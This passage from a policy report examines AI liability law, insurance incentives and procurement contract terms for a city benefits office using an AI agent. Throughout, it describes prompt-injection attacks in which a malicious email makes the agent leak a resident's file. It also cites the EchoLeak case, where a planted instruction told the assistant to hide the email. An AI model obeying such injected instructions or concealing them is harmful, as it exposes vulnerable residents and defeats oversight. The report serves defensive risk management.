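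Claims that depend on proving fault remain harder to win. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a European Parliament debate in October 2026 about reviving it. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, saying everyone expects the manufacturer to pay for the latter. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in its AI Act.

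Neither argument addresses people who lose money or suffer some other harm that the new product rules leave out. A revived directive would matter most for them, because those rules already cover an AI product that injures someone, while the AI Act mainly sets duties for firms and does not provide compensation for victims.

### Legal protection for certified firms

In the United States, the main dispute has been over whether certification should protect a firm from lawsuits. The March 2025 version of California's bill SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI models and applications. It would have given firms a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage if the product was certified at the time, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

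The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a taxi company that notices serious faults in certified driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the family could not have sued the company or the developer. The committee's analysts warned that deployers would have a reason not to look for dangers, because knowing about them might count as evidence of intent. They also expected certifiers to compete for customers by lowering their standards. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

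The bill's supporters, who included academics and civil society experts, argued that AI changes too quickly for ordinary regulation and that independent experts could keep standards up to date. Legal protection also gives firms a strong reason to volunteer for inspection. Ohio has had a similar law since 2018, which gives businesses a defence against some data-breach claims if their security programmes follow a recognised framework.

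Such a defence can work well if the standard requires nearly everything a careful firm would do. But a certified agent may be vulnerable to a new prompt injection attack within weeks. A deployer with immunity would then save nothing by spending $8,000 on a control that the certificate didn't require, however much harm the control prevented.

After the committee's criticism, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, weakened the defence to a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a claimant could rebut with evidence. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* show that legislators later removed the presumption too. A version from summer 2026 would have required a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), but that provision also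 disappeared.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a pared-down SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, makes an audit that follows a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm. The state will designate independent verifiers, but no firm has to use one. Firms may pay their verifiers at market rates, though not on terms that depend on the result.

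The outcome is close to what the Consumer Attorneys of California asked for in 2025, when they argued that courts could already consider whether a defendant had met a good standard. It also fits the evidence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes tests that reliably measure what assessors want as "notoriously difficult" to construct, so a court should be free to examine how good an audit was. The software industry group BSA opposed even the voluntary scheme, partly because it saw too few safeguards to ensure that verifiers are competent. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, but the state has until 2028 to write the rules for verifiers.

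Other American laws and proposals would increase firms' duties. Illinois now requires yearly independent audits of major developers of advanced AI, as Fox-Sowell (2026) reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. A draft Senate bill would impose a duty of care on AI firms but override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Its effect on victims would depend on which state laws it displaced.

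### How insurance can discourage a control

Liability gives a firm a reason to take care because the firm expects to pay, but insurance can weaken that reason. Suppose the office itself pays for every incident and is considering the same control as before, which costs $8,000 a year and halves the number of incidents. The policy is the one from the pricing example, with a $100,000 deductible, a $2 million limit and a premium of about $13,300.

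| Office's position | Annual cost without the control | Annual cost with it, before paying for it | Saving | Does the office buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
| Insured, premium stays the same | $25,300 | $19,300 | $6,000 | No |
| Insured, premium also halves | $25,300 | $12,700 | About $12,700 | Yes |

With a fixed premium, the office saves only on the losses it pays itself, and the insurer saves the other $4,000. This is moral hazard, and it doesn't require recklessness, since a sensible manager will turn down a control that costs $8,000 and saves the office $6,000.

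If the premium halves too, the insured office has more reason to buy the control than an uninsured one, because the premium includes the insurer's overheads and profit as well as expected claims. A 15% discount would be enough for the office to break even, since it needs only another $2,000. The discount has to be bigger if the insurance covers more. With a $4 million limit, the control would save the office only $2,000 in its own losses, so the office would need a discount of more than 22%.

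An insurer can offer this discount only if it can tell which offices have the control. Suppose half of them do and it can't tell which. Its expected claims are $4,000 a year for an office with the control and $8,000 for one without, so at the same 60% loss ratio it has to charge everyone $10,000. An office with the control would pay about $6,700 if the price reflected its own risk, so it may decide that the policy is a bad deal. As careful offices leave, the insurer has to raise its price towards $13,300 for those that remain, which economists call adverse selection.

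Malpractice insurance for American anaesthetists is an encouraging example. From the 1980s, insurers and the anaesthetists' professional society studied past claims to identify the safest practices, and insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted them. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, deaths fell from one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better monitoring equipment arrived in the same period, so the discounts can't explain the whole decline. Anaesthetists also didn't face attackers trying to defeat their precautions, as firms do with prompt injection.

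### What cyber insurers asked about

Cyber insurance is a closer precedent because its customers face attackers. In 2019 Sasha Romanosky and colleagues at the RAND Corporation published a study of more than 100 cyber policies that insurers had filed with American state regulators. The filings contained the questionnaires applicants completed and the formulas that set their premiums, so the researchers could compare the questions insurers asked with the factors that affected the premium.

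The questionnaires covered technology, procedures, organisation and legal compliance, but paid little attention to the security of a customer's own suppliers. Some insurers charged a nearly flat rate, and others based the price on a firm's revenue, its industry and the amount of cover. Only the more sophisticated formulas adjusted the price for particular security controls. Customers of the simpler insurers, like the office with the fixed premium, would therefore not pay less if they added those controls.

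The filings have limits as evidence. They show the formulas but not how often underwriters used their own judgement to offer a discount or refuse an applicant. They also come from the years before heavy ransomware losses, when insurers were making good profits and competing hard for customers.

### Ransomware and tighter requirements

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. As attacks spread, American cyber insurers' claims rose from about 45% of premiums in 2019 to about 67% in 2020, according to state insurance regulators. The broker Marsh reported that American cyber insurance prices were 130% higher in the last quarter of 2021 than a year earlier.

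Insurers also became stricter about security, and many began to require multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. In a 2022 survey by the security firm Sophos, 97% of organisations with cyber insurance said they had changed their defences to improve their insurance position. Sophos sells such defences, and the survey did not measure whether respondents had fewer attacks. Still, it suggests that customers respond to insurers' demands.

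*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could have limited the surge by requiring these controls earlier. Competition made that difficult, because an insurer that asked for more than its rivals lost customers. The paper predicts the same problem with AI agents and recommends that reinsurers and regulators press for minimum requirements before the losses occur.

A requirement also does little good if the insurer can't check it. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked an American court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had said in its application that it used multi-factor authentication. Travelers investigated after the attack and alleged that the company had used it only to protect its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy, leaving the company without cover for the attack.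 Because Travelers discovered the problem only after the attack, the premium couldn't have encouraged the company to fix it beforehand.

### Are insured firms more secure?

Comparing insured firms with uninsured ones isn't enough to show whether insurance makes firms more careful. Firms that expect attacks are more likely to buy insurance, and insured firms have more reason to report an incident. Either could make insurance look harmful when it isn't. But insurers turn away firms with poor security, which could make insurance look more helpful than it is. A convincing study would need to offer discounts or inspections to some firms at random and count the successful attacks, and nobody seems to have published one.

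The available research is mostly discouraging. In 2020, Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore reviewed how insurers might improve security and concluded that market pressures limited most of the methods. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reached a similar view in 2021, after insurers had begun to tighten their terms but before the effects were clear.

There is some evidence that insurers could find out which security controls matter. In 2023 Marsh compared its customers' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. Firms that had configured their systems strictly, for example by switching off features they did not need, were less than a fifth as likely to have an incident. These firms were probably more careful in other ways, so the configuration may explain only part of the difference.

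Insurance may also increase the ransoms that victims pay after an attack. Tom Meurs and colleagues studied 481 ransomware attacks known to the Dutch police and an incident-response company from 2019 to 2023. Insured victims were no more likely to pay a ransom, but those who did paid about 2.8 times as much as uninsured victims who paid. Larger ransoms attract more criminals, who may then attack other firms. An insurer has little reason to consider the harm to those firms when it decides whether to pay.

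Insurers' influence is limited by how little they cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites estimates that insurance pays for 1% to 10% of all cyber losses, and reports that insurers pass half their cyber premiums on to reinsurers. An insurer that has passed on half the risk gains less from making its customers safer.

### NotPetya and war exclusions

After the NotPetya attack of 2017, companies that thought they were insured spent years trying to collect. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military for the malware, which was aimed at Ukraine but spread to companies around the world. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government.

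A New Jersey court ruled for Merck, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. The judges held that the exclusion was meant for military action and did not cover an attack that reached an ordinary company through accounting software. Merck and its remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's highest court heard the case. The food company Mondelez, which had claimed more than $100 million, settled a similar dispute with Zurich in 2022.

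From March 2023, Lloyd's also required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude losses from certain state-backed attacks, including those that seriously damage a country's ability to function. The new wording is clearer, but insurers and policyholders can still dispute who was behind an attack and how serious it was for the country.

Exclusions of this kind do little to encourage care. A firm should have more reason to protect itself if it knows it might not be paid, but Merck thought it was covered until it made a claim. The exclusion also depends on who the attacker is, which the customer can't control. If a foreign intelligence service sent a malicious email to 1,000 benefits offices, an office that had restricted its agent's access to files could lose its cover along with one that had not.

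### Checking the controls on an agent

Insurers of AI agents don't yet seem to know their customers' controls well. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey of businesses, only one in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Underwriters may have picked firms with better controls, but according to the paper, this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

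Some controls on agents should be easier to check than the habits of a company's staff. An insurer can inspect the software that limits the benefits office's agent to the sender's file, send the agent test emails and require the office to report any change. It could then give the 15% discount with some confidence. A promise that clerks read every draft carefully before sending it is much harder to verify, so an insurer might end up giving a discount for checks that the clerks don't do.

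Even an accurate discount doesn't account for harm that never leads to a claim, such as a leak that residents never trace to the office. Requiring the office to tell residents about every leak would do more to fix this than improving the questionnaire.

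## What procurement rules require and how a contract can allocate the risk

A law can require the office to tell residents about a leak, and a contract can require the supplier to tell the office. None of the main American and European rules on AI procurement and product security clearly bars suppliers from selling agents that can be tricked. They mostly require security in proportion to the risk, and several allow for some remaining risk.

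### The US defence authorisation act and CMMC

The National Defense Authorization Act for 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to write a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must address protection against "adversarial prompt injection" and other threats, and set standards for testing and monitoring. Congress did not specify how much protection is enough. A report to Congress on the department's existing practices was due by 31 August 2026.

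According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the Secretary has to develop a "risk-based" security framework for contractors, with protection proportional to the harm if someone stole an AI system or tampered with it. The Secretary also has to weigh the benefits of extra security against how much it would slow AI development. Requiring immunity to prompt injection would be hard to reconcile with that instruction, because it would mean giving up most agents. Section 1513 sets a deadline for a progress update but not for the framework, and contractors will have to follow the framework only once the department amends its procurement rules or takes similar action.

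The framework should, as far as feasible, extend existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which covers how defence contractors protect government information on their own computers. Level 1 has 15 basic requirements, and contractors assess themselves. Level 2 has 110, and many contractors need an outside assessor. Level 3 adds 24, which government assessors check. A contractor can get conditional level 2 status with 80% of the points if it meets the most important requirements, but it must close the remaining gaps within 180 days.

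Even the American military's certificate temporarily allows some gaps. The certificate covers a contractor's network but not the agents the contractor sells, though the new framework could add requirements for those agents.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges contracts that agencies across the US government use, so its standard terms affect many suppliers. In March 2026 it published a draft clause for AI contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The draft required suppliers to protect government data with "reasonable" safeguards and report confirmed or suspected security incidents within 72 hours. The government could test the system with its own benchmarks at any time. The system also had to summarise the steps between an input and its output, which would help an investigator trace a leak back to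 the email that caused it. The draft did not mention prompt injection.

Suppliers disliked much of GSA's March draft, including its complete ban on foreign AI components, and GSA published a revised draft in June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the two. The June draft covered only language models that process government data, and it replaced the ban on foreign components with a preference for American-controlled models. But it was stricter about truthfulness and political neutrality, requiring contractors to ensure that an AI system had both, whereas the March draft had required only "commercial efforts" to ensure this.

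The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association, argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) that no available language model can guarantee accurate answers, so an absolute duty would make contractors liable for "an inherent characteristic of the technology", however careful they were. The argument applies equally well to a guarantee against prompt injection.

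The coalition also pointed out that most contractors build on another company's model. Under the June draft, a contractor could show that it had supervised the developer either by passing on the clause's requirements or by getting a signed statement that the developer had met them, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*. The coalition replied that the major developers sell on fixed terms and don't accept such requirements or sign such statements for individual customers. The coalition's members would benefit from lighter duties, but a small supplier does have little power over the company whose model it uses.

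GSA softened its truthfulness requirement. The final clause calls for "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation, which lets GSA use it before formal rulemaking. The government can suspend a model at any time, and a contractor has seven days to report a change that materially weakens its safeguards.

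The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that the clause covers agents and requires contractors to use "best efforts" when vetting subcontractors. Neither Wiley's account nor Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) mentions a guarantee against prompt injection. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, told Will that parts of the clause could still discourage technology companies from selling to government.

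### Three European texts

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist outsiders who try to change the systems' behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, suppliers must also take measures against inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. A malicious email fits that description, though the article does not use the term prompt injection. Article 9 requires the supplier to judge the residual risk "acceptable", so the Act does not require it to be zero.

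These duties do not apply yet because an amendment postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for benefits. An agent that decided claims would be on the list, but one that only told residents their payment dates might not be.

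The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring immunity to prompt injection. From 11 December 2027, suppliers of software and connected devices must sell them "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Prompt injection is a known vulnerability, so a strict reader could conclude that the Act bans every agent that reads text from untrusted sources.

The requirement can be read more sensibly, because it depends on an assessment of the product's risks and the Act counts a vulnerability as exploitable only if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". If software outside the model stops the benefits office's agent from opening the former partner's file, an email that fools the model cannot be used to steal it. A supplier whose agent can open every file would find it much harder to argue that the vulnerability is not exploitable. The requirement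 does not apply yet, so no court has interpreted it. An agent sold purely as an online service may fall outside the Act. The Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and a supplier that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning.

ETSI, a European standards body, is the most open about threats that nobody can remove. Its voluntary baseline security standard for AI, EN 304 223, dates from December 2025 and grew out of a British government code of practice. The standard treats indirect prompt injection as one of the threats particular to AI. It requires a developer that finds a threat it cannot resolve to tell the organisations that run the system, so that they can plan for it. The benefits office could ask each bidder for that disclosure, and would have good reason to reject a bidder that claimed to have nothing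 to disclose about prompt injection.

### Authorisation to operate

American federal agencies already have a procedure for using systems that are not perfectly secure. Before an agency switches on an information system, a senior official has to sign an authorisation to operate, explicitly accepting the risk to the agency, other organisations and individuals. The official bases the decision on a plan listing the safeguards, an assessor's report on how well they work, and a schedule for fixing the weaknesses the assessor found. The official can refuse or attach conditions. A supplier can provide the evidence but cannot accept the risk on the government's behalf.

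Federal rules do not bind a city, but the benefits office could copy the procedure. Its director might sign a page stating that a malicious email could make the agent misstate someone's entitlement, that clerks check a sample of replies each week, and that she accepts the remaining risk for one year. If the agent later causes this kind of harm, the signed page will show that she knew of the risk.

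A signature does not make the agent safer, though. An official who receives several hundred pages the day before a launch may sign without reading them. The risk she accepts also falls mostly on residents. Publishing a short version of the page would at least let them object.

### The False Claims Act

A supplier that knowingly misrepresents its security to win federal money can lose the contract and, under the False Claims Act, owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim for payment. Reckless disregard for the truth counts as knowledge. An employee who uncovers the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

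The defence contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 on a security scale that runs from −203 to 110. A consultant later put the score at −142, and the company took almost a year to correct its report. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case. Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, settled the same year for $9.8 million over allegations that it had misrepresented its products' security. The Justice Department argued that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine. No court ruled on the allegations in either case.

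A supplier that certified immunity from prompt injection to a federal agency would contradict the published warnings of security agencies and the model developers. Its engineers would probably know this, and any of them could sue. A supplier that instead promises a specific control, tests it properly and makes an honest mistake may have broken the contract, but it has not committed fraud.

The government must also prove that the false statement was material, meaning that it mattered to the decision to pay. In 2016 the Supreme Court held that paying a supplier despite knowing that it has not met a requirement is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An agency that demands immunity to prompt injection, knowing that nobody can provide it, may therefore weaken its own case. The Act could apply to the benefits office's contract if federal money helps pay for it, and many states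 have similar laws.

### What an absolute warranty does to a tender

A warranty is a contractual promise that something is true or will stay true. If the promise proves false, the supplier owes compensation even if it was careful. The benefits office could ask every bidder to warrant that no prompt injection will ever succeed, and to pay for all the harm if one does.

The example in the table uses the same incidents as before, so an agent without extra controls causes an average of $20,000 of harm a year. An $8,000 control halves that. Supplying the agent costs $100,000 a year. Each bidder charges its costs plus what it expects to pay under the warranty, but a supplier cannot pay more than it owns.

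| Bidder | Buys the control? | Annual bid | Expected harm the bidder could not pay for | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large supplier | Yes | $118,000 | $0 | $118,000 |
| Supplier with $1 million in assets | No | $107,600 | $12,400 | $120,000 |
| Supplier with $100,000 in assets | No | $104,000 | $16,000 | $120,000 |

The lowest bid comes from the supplier least able to keep its promise. Once the office counts the harm that the warranty would not cover, the lowest and middle bids tie for the worst value. An office that has to accept the lowest price will still choose the lowest bid.

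In practice, the large supplier would either raise its bid substantially or withdraw, because it cannot estimate the number of successful attacks with much confidence, and one flaw that caused a large leak at 1,000 offices would cost it $4.1 billion. A supplier that had never thought about prompt injection would charge nothing for the risk.

When no supplier can honestly promise immunity to prompt injection, a supplier's refusal to warrant it is no evidence of a bad product. Demanding a warranty is reasonable when a good supplier can keep the promise and a bad one cannot. The supplier knows its product far better than the procurement office does, so its willingness to sign should then be informative, and a supplier that can pay for a breach has a strong incentive to prevent attacks.

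An absolute promise to limit what the agent can do, for example to opening only the sender's file, is much more useful. A good supplier can keep it, and the office can prove a breach from the logs without having to show how the attacker fooled the model.

### Forbidden uses and limits on access

The office could therefore ask for eight terms in place of the immunity warranty. The first is a list of forbidden uses. The agent may not decide claims, make payments or change anyone's bank details. It may not handle the file of any resident the office has marked as at risk from another person. A clerk answers those residents instead.

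The office can check this by trying each forbidden action itself every month. The most likely failure is that the former partner never told the office she was in danger, so nobody marked her file. Managers may also make exceptions, such as connecting the agent to the payments system for a few weeks during a backlog, so the contract should forbid any new use without written approval from the person responsible for the risk.

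The next term limits data and actions for everyone else. It restricts the agent to the sender's file and registered address, and to 300 files a day. If a fault defeats the first two limits, the daily limit should keep a small leak from growing to thousands of files overnight. The office can test all three limits with emails from invented residents.

These limits work only if the office's records are correct. The man could phone the office, pretend to be his former partner and ask it to change her registered email address. The agent would then send him her details without breaking any rule. The supplier would have kept its promise and the office would be at fault, so the office needs a proper identity check before it changes an address.

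### Adaptive tests and when to repeat them

Under the testing term, the office chooses an independent tester and the supplier pays. The tester has ten working days and receives the agent's standing instructions and the result of every attempt, so that it can adapt its attacks. Any reply that contains details from another resident's file is a failure. For harm that software cannot rule out, such as a misstated entitlement, the tester reports how often attacks succeeded and the office decides whether that rate is tolerable. Requiring that no attack of any kind succeed would in effect restore the immunity guarantee.

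The supplier has to arrange a new test before it changes the model, the standing instructions, the tools or the data the agent can reach. It also has to arrange one after a published attack on the same product, and every three months regardless. The supplier can release an urgent security repair immediately and test it within ten days, so that the contract does not delay the fix for a vulnerability like EchoLeak.

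GSA's March draft is a useful template. It required contractors to make a reasonable effort to give the government 30 days with a major new version of a model before withdrawing the old one, and 15 days with a minor version. The final clause also combines notice of changes with access to the new model and tests by the buyer, and *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy this combination. With notice alone, the office would know when it will lose its old model, but not whether the new one resists attacks any better.

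The main weakness is that the supplier may not know about a change. The coalition told GSA that contractors often learn of a change only if the developer publishes release notes. The supplier could pay for a fixed version of the model, though developers eventually retire old versions. The office could also send the agent a few known attacks every night, using invented residents, and stop the agent automatically if one succeeds. This would cost little and catch some unannounced changes, but would not catch a new kind of attack.

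### Incident notice and a named risk owner

GSA's drafts used federal law's definition of a security incident, and the coalition complained that the drafts did not separate AI incidents from ordinary ones. This could matter to the benefits office, because if the man sends an ordinary email and the agent answers it, a supplier could argue that nobody broke into anything. The contract should therefore define an incident as any action the agent takes because of instructions from someone not entitled to give them. The definition should include successful attempts that caused no harm, because the next one might cause some.

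The supplier has to tell the office within 24 hours of discovering an incident. GSA's 72-hour deadline would be too slow for a woman whose address has just reached a man she fears. The office then has to warn her the same day, by phone if possible, because he may be able to read her email.

A supplier can't report an incident it doesn't notice, and the EchoLeak email included an instruction that the assistant not mention the email. The office can test the supplier's monitoring by arranging for a harmless planted attack to succeed on a test copy of the agent. If the supplier doesn't report the attack, the monitoring has failed. The supplier also needs to keep full logs long enough to cover incidents that are discovered late. GSA's March draft required 90 days after an incident, but a resident may take a year to find out how somebody got her address. Longer storage carries its own risk, because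 the logs contain residents' details that a thief could steal.

The contract also names one senior person at the office as the risk owner, who signs a statement like the director's before the agent goes live. The approval expires after a year, or sooner if a test fails or the agent is put to a new use. It is easier to check that a signature is current than that the risk owner understood what she signed, so she should have to attend the tester's presentation and record her reasons. If she leaves the job, the agent stops until a successor signs, so that someone still at the office is responsible for the risk if there is a leak.

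### Insurance and a capped indemnity

The supplier must carry at least $4 million of liability insurance that expressly covers losses from prompt injection. The policy must have no exclusion for AI or for failures of the underlying model, and must treat all the leaks caused by one email as one incident. The office's lawyer should read the policy itself, because the one-page certificate that brokers issue usually leaves out the exclusions and gives the office no rights against the insurer.

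A policy can meet all of these conditions and still pay very little. If the $4 million is the most the insurer will pay in a year and one flaw hits all 1,000 of the supplier's customers, they get an average of $4,000 each. The office should ask for a limit reserved for its own contract, which will cost more. Many liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so the office should require the supplier to keep its cover for three years after the contract ends. The supplier could also lose its cover in a dispute over its insurance application, as in the Travelers case.

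An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover specified losses of another party. Here the supplier promises to pay the office's investigation costs and any compensation the office owes residents if the agent breaks one of its limits. The supplier's liability is capped at $4.1 million, the cost of a large incident in the example, but the cap does not apply if the supplier concealed a flaw it knew about. The office bears the losses that result from its own decisions, such as changing a registered address without checking who asked.

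Suppliers usually want a much lower cap, often a year's fees or less. The final GSA clause caps liability at 25% of the order, but only for the cost of removing a system after the government ends a contract because of the supplier's failure. On a contract worth $118,000 a year, a 25% cap would be $29,500, which would not cover one small leak at $100,000.

A high cap helps only if the supplier can pay, so the office should compare it with the supplier's accounts and insurance every year. The two sides may also dispute whose mistake caused the leak, and they will need the logs to settle it. The indemnity does not directly compensate the former partner, who did not sign the contract. The office could add a clause letting residents claim a fixed sum, perhaps $20,000, from the supplier when the agent discloses their address. She could then pay for a move without first proving that anyone was careless.

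### The right to leave

The last term lets the office suspend the agent at any time, for any reason, and end the contract without a fee if the supplier does not fix a failed test within 30 days. The 30-day period protects the supplier. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that GSA's March draft had no such protection, and that the June draft added written notice and a chance to fix the problem before the government could end a contract over the truthfulness and neutrality rules. Giving the supplier this time is fair as long as the agent stays switched off in the meantime.

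The supplier also has to return the office's records in a standard format that another system can read, and then delete its own copies. The office should test the export in the first month, before it depends on the supplier.

The right to suspend the agent is little use if the office has nobody left to answer the email. An office that cuts its clerks from twelve to two after buying the agent will hesitate to suspend it, even when it should. The office could keep enough trained staff to answer urgent messages, and rehearse once a quarter by switching the agent off for a day. Their wages reduce the saving from the agent, so the office should count them before it decides to buy.

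### Small suppliers

Terms like these favour large companies. Suppose the tests, logs and legal work cost a supplier $60,000 a year, however many customers it has. That is $60 per customer for a supplier with 1,000 customers, but $12,000 per customer for one with five, which is more than the price difference between many bids. An insurer may also refuse to sell $4 million of cover to a new firm with no record. PSC, an association of government contractors, asked GSA for a phased timetable and lighter compliance burdens (PSC, 2026), even though GSA's clause required less than the office's contract would.

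The office could require less testing and insurance where the agent can do less harm. A small supplier whose agent only writes drafts from published benefit rules, with no access to case files, might need one test a year and ordinary business insurance. This is better than dropping the insurance requirement for small firms, which are the least able to pay for damage without it.

For agents with more access, several cities could pay for one test of the shared product and each check its own settings. They could also buy the insurance themselves, as owners of large building projects sometimes do with one policy that covers every contractor on the site. Each supplier should still pay the deductible, to limit moral hazard.

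The coalition also suggested that GSA negotiate terms with the main model developers and publish a list of those that accept them. A small supplier could then choose a developer from the list instead of asking for terms that a developer would refuse to discuss. A city has less bargaining power than the US government but could use the same list.

### Requiring audits and AI cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) recommends that governments buying AI also require independent audits of the most advanced model developers, with the strongest requirements in areas such as health and defence. The auditors would see confidential information and examine the whole company, including its security and its internal use of AI. Governments would also require these developers to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks, through either a specialist or a general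 policy.

The two requirements should support each other. A party that knows it would pay for an AI loss has a financial reason to prefer models that have passed an audit, which gives developers a reason to seek one. A procurement rule is also milder than an industry-wide law, because a developer that objects can decline to sell to the government. An audit could check the developer's published attack success rates, which neither the benefits office nor a small supplier could do alone.

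But the audit would leave out much of what matters to the office. Brundage and colleagues concentrate on developers and accept that organisations further down the supply chain raise different problems. A developer could pass with excellent marks even if the office's supplier gave its agent access to every file. They also warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so the office would still need to run its own tests whenever the agent changed.

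There may also be too few good auditors. The paper sets out four levels of assurance and says the two highest are not yet feasible. It warns that "asking the impossible" of auditors would encourage them to cut corners, much as a tender that demands immunity to prompt injection would encourage suppliers to do. A government could avoid this problem by starting with the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, and raising the requirement as more auditors become available.

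The insurance requirement needs more detail to be useful. A policy could explicitly cover AI but exclude prompt injection, or its limit could be far too low for a flaw in a model that thousands of organisations use. The recommendation is aimed at developers, but the largest could pay most claims themselves, so compulsory cover might mainly raise their prices. It would do more good for suppliers that could not pay claims themselves.

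Some of the paper's authors also have a stake in its advice. Two work for AIUC, which sells both certification and insurance, and another works for Fathom, which hoped to certify AI under California's bill. The paper lists these affiliations and states that not every author endorses every claim. A government that adopted the proposal should let any qualified auditor or insurer compete for the work.
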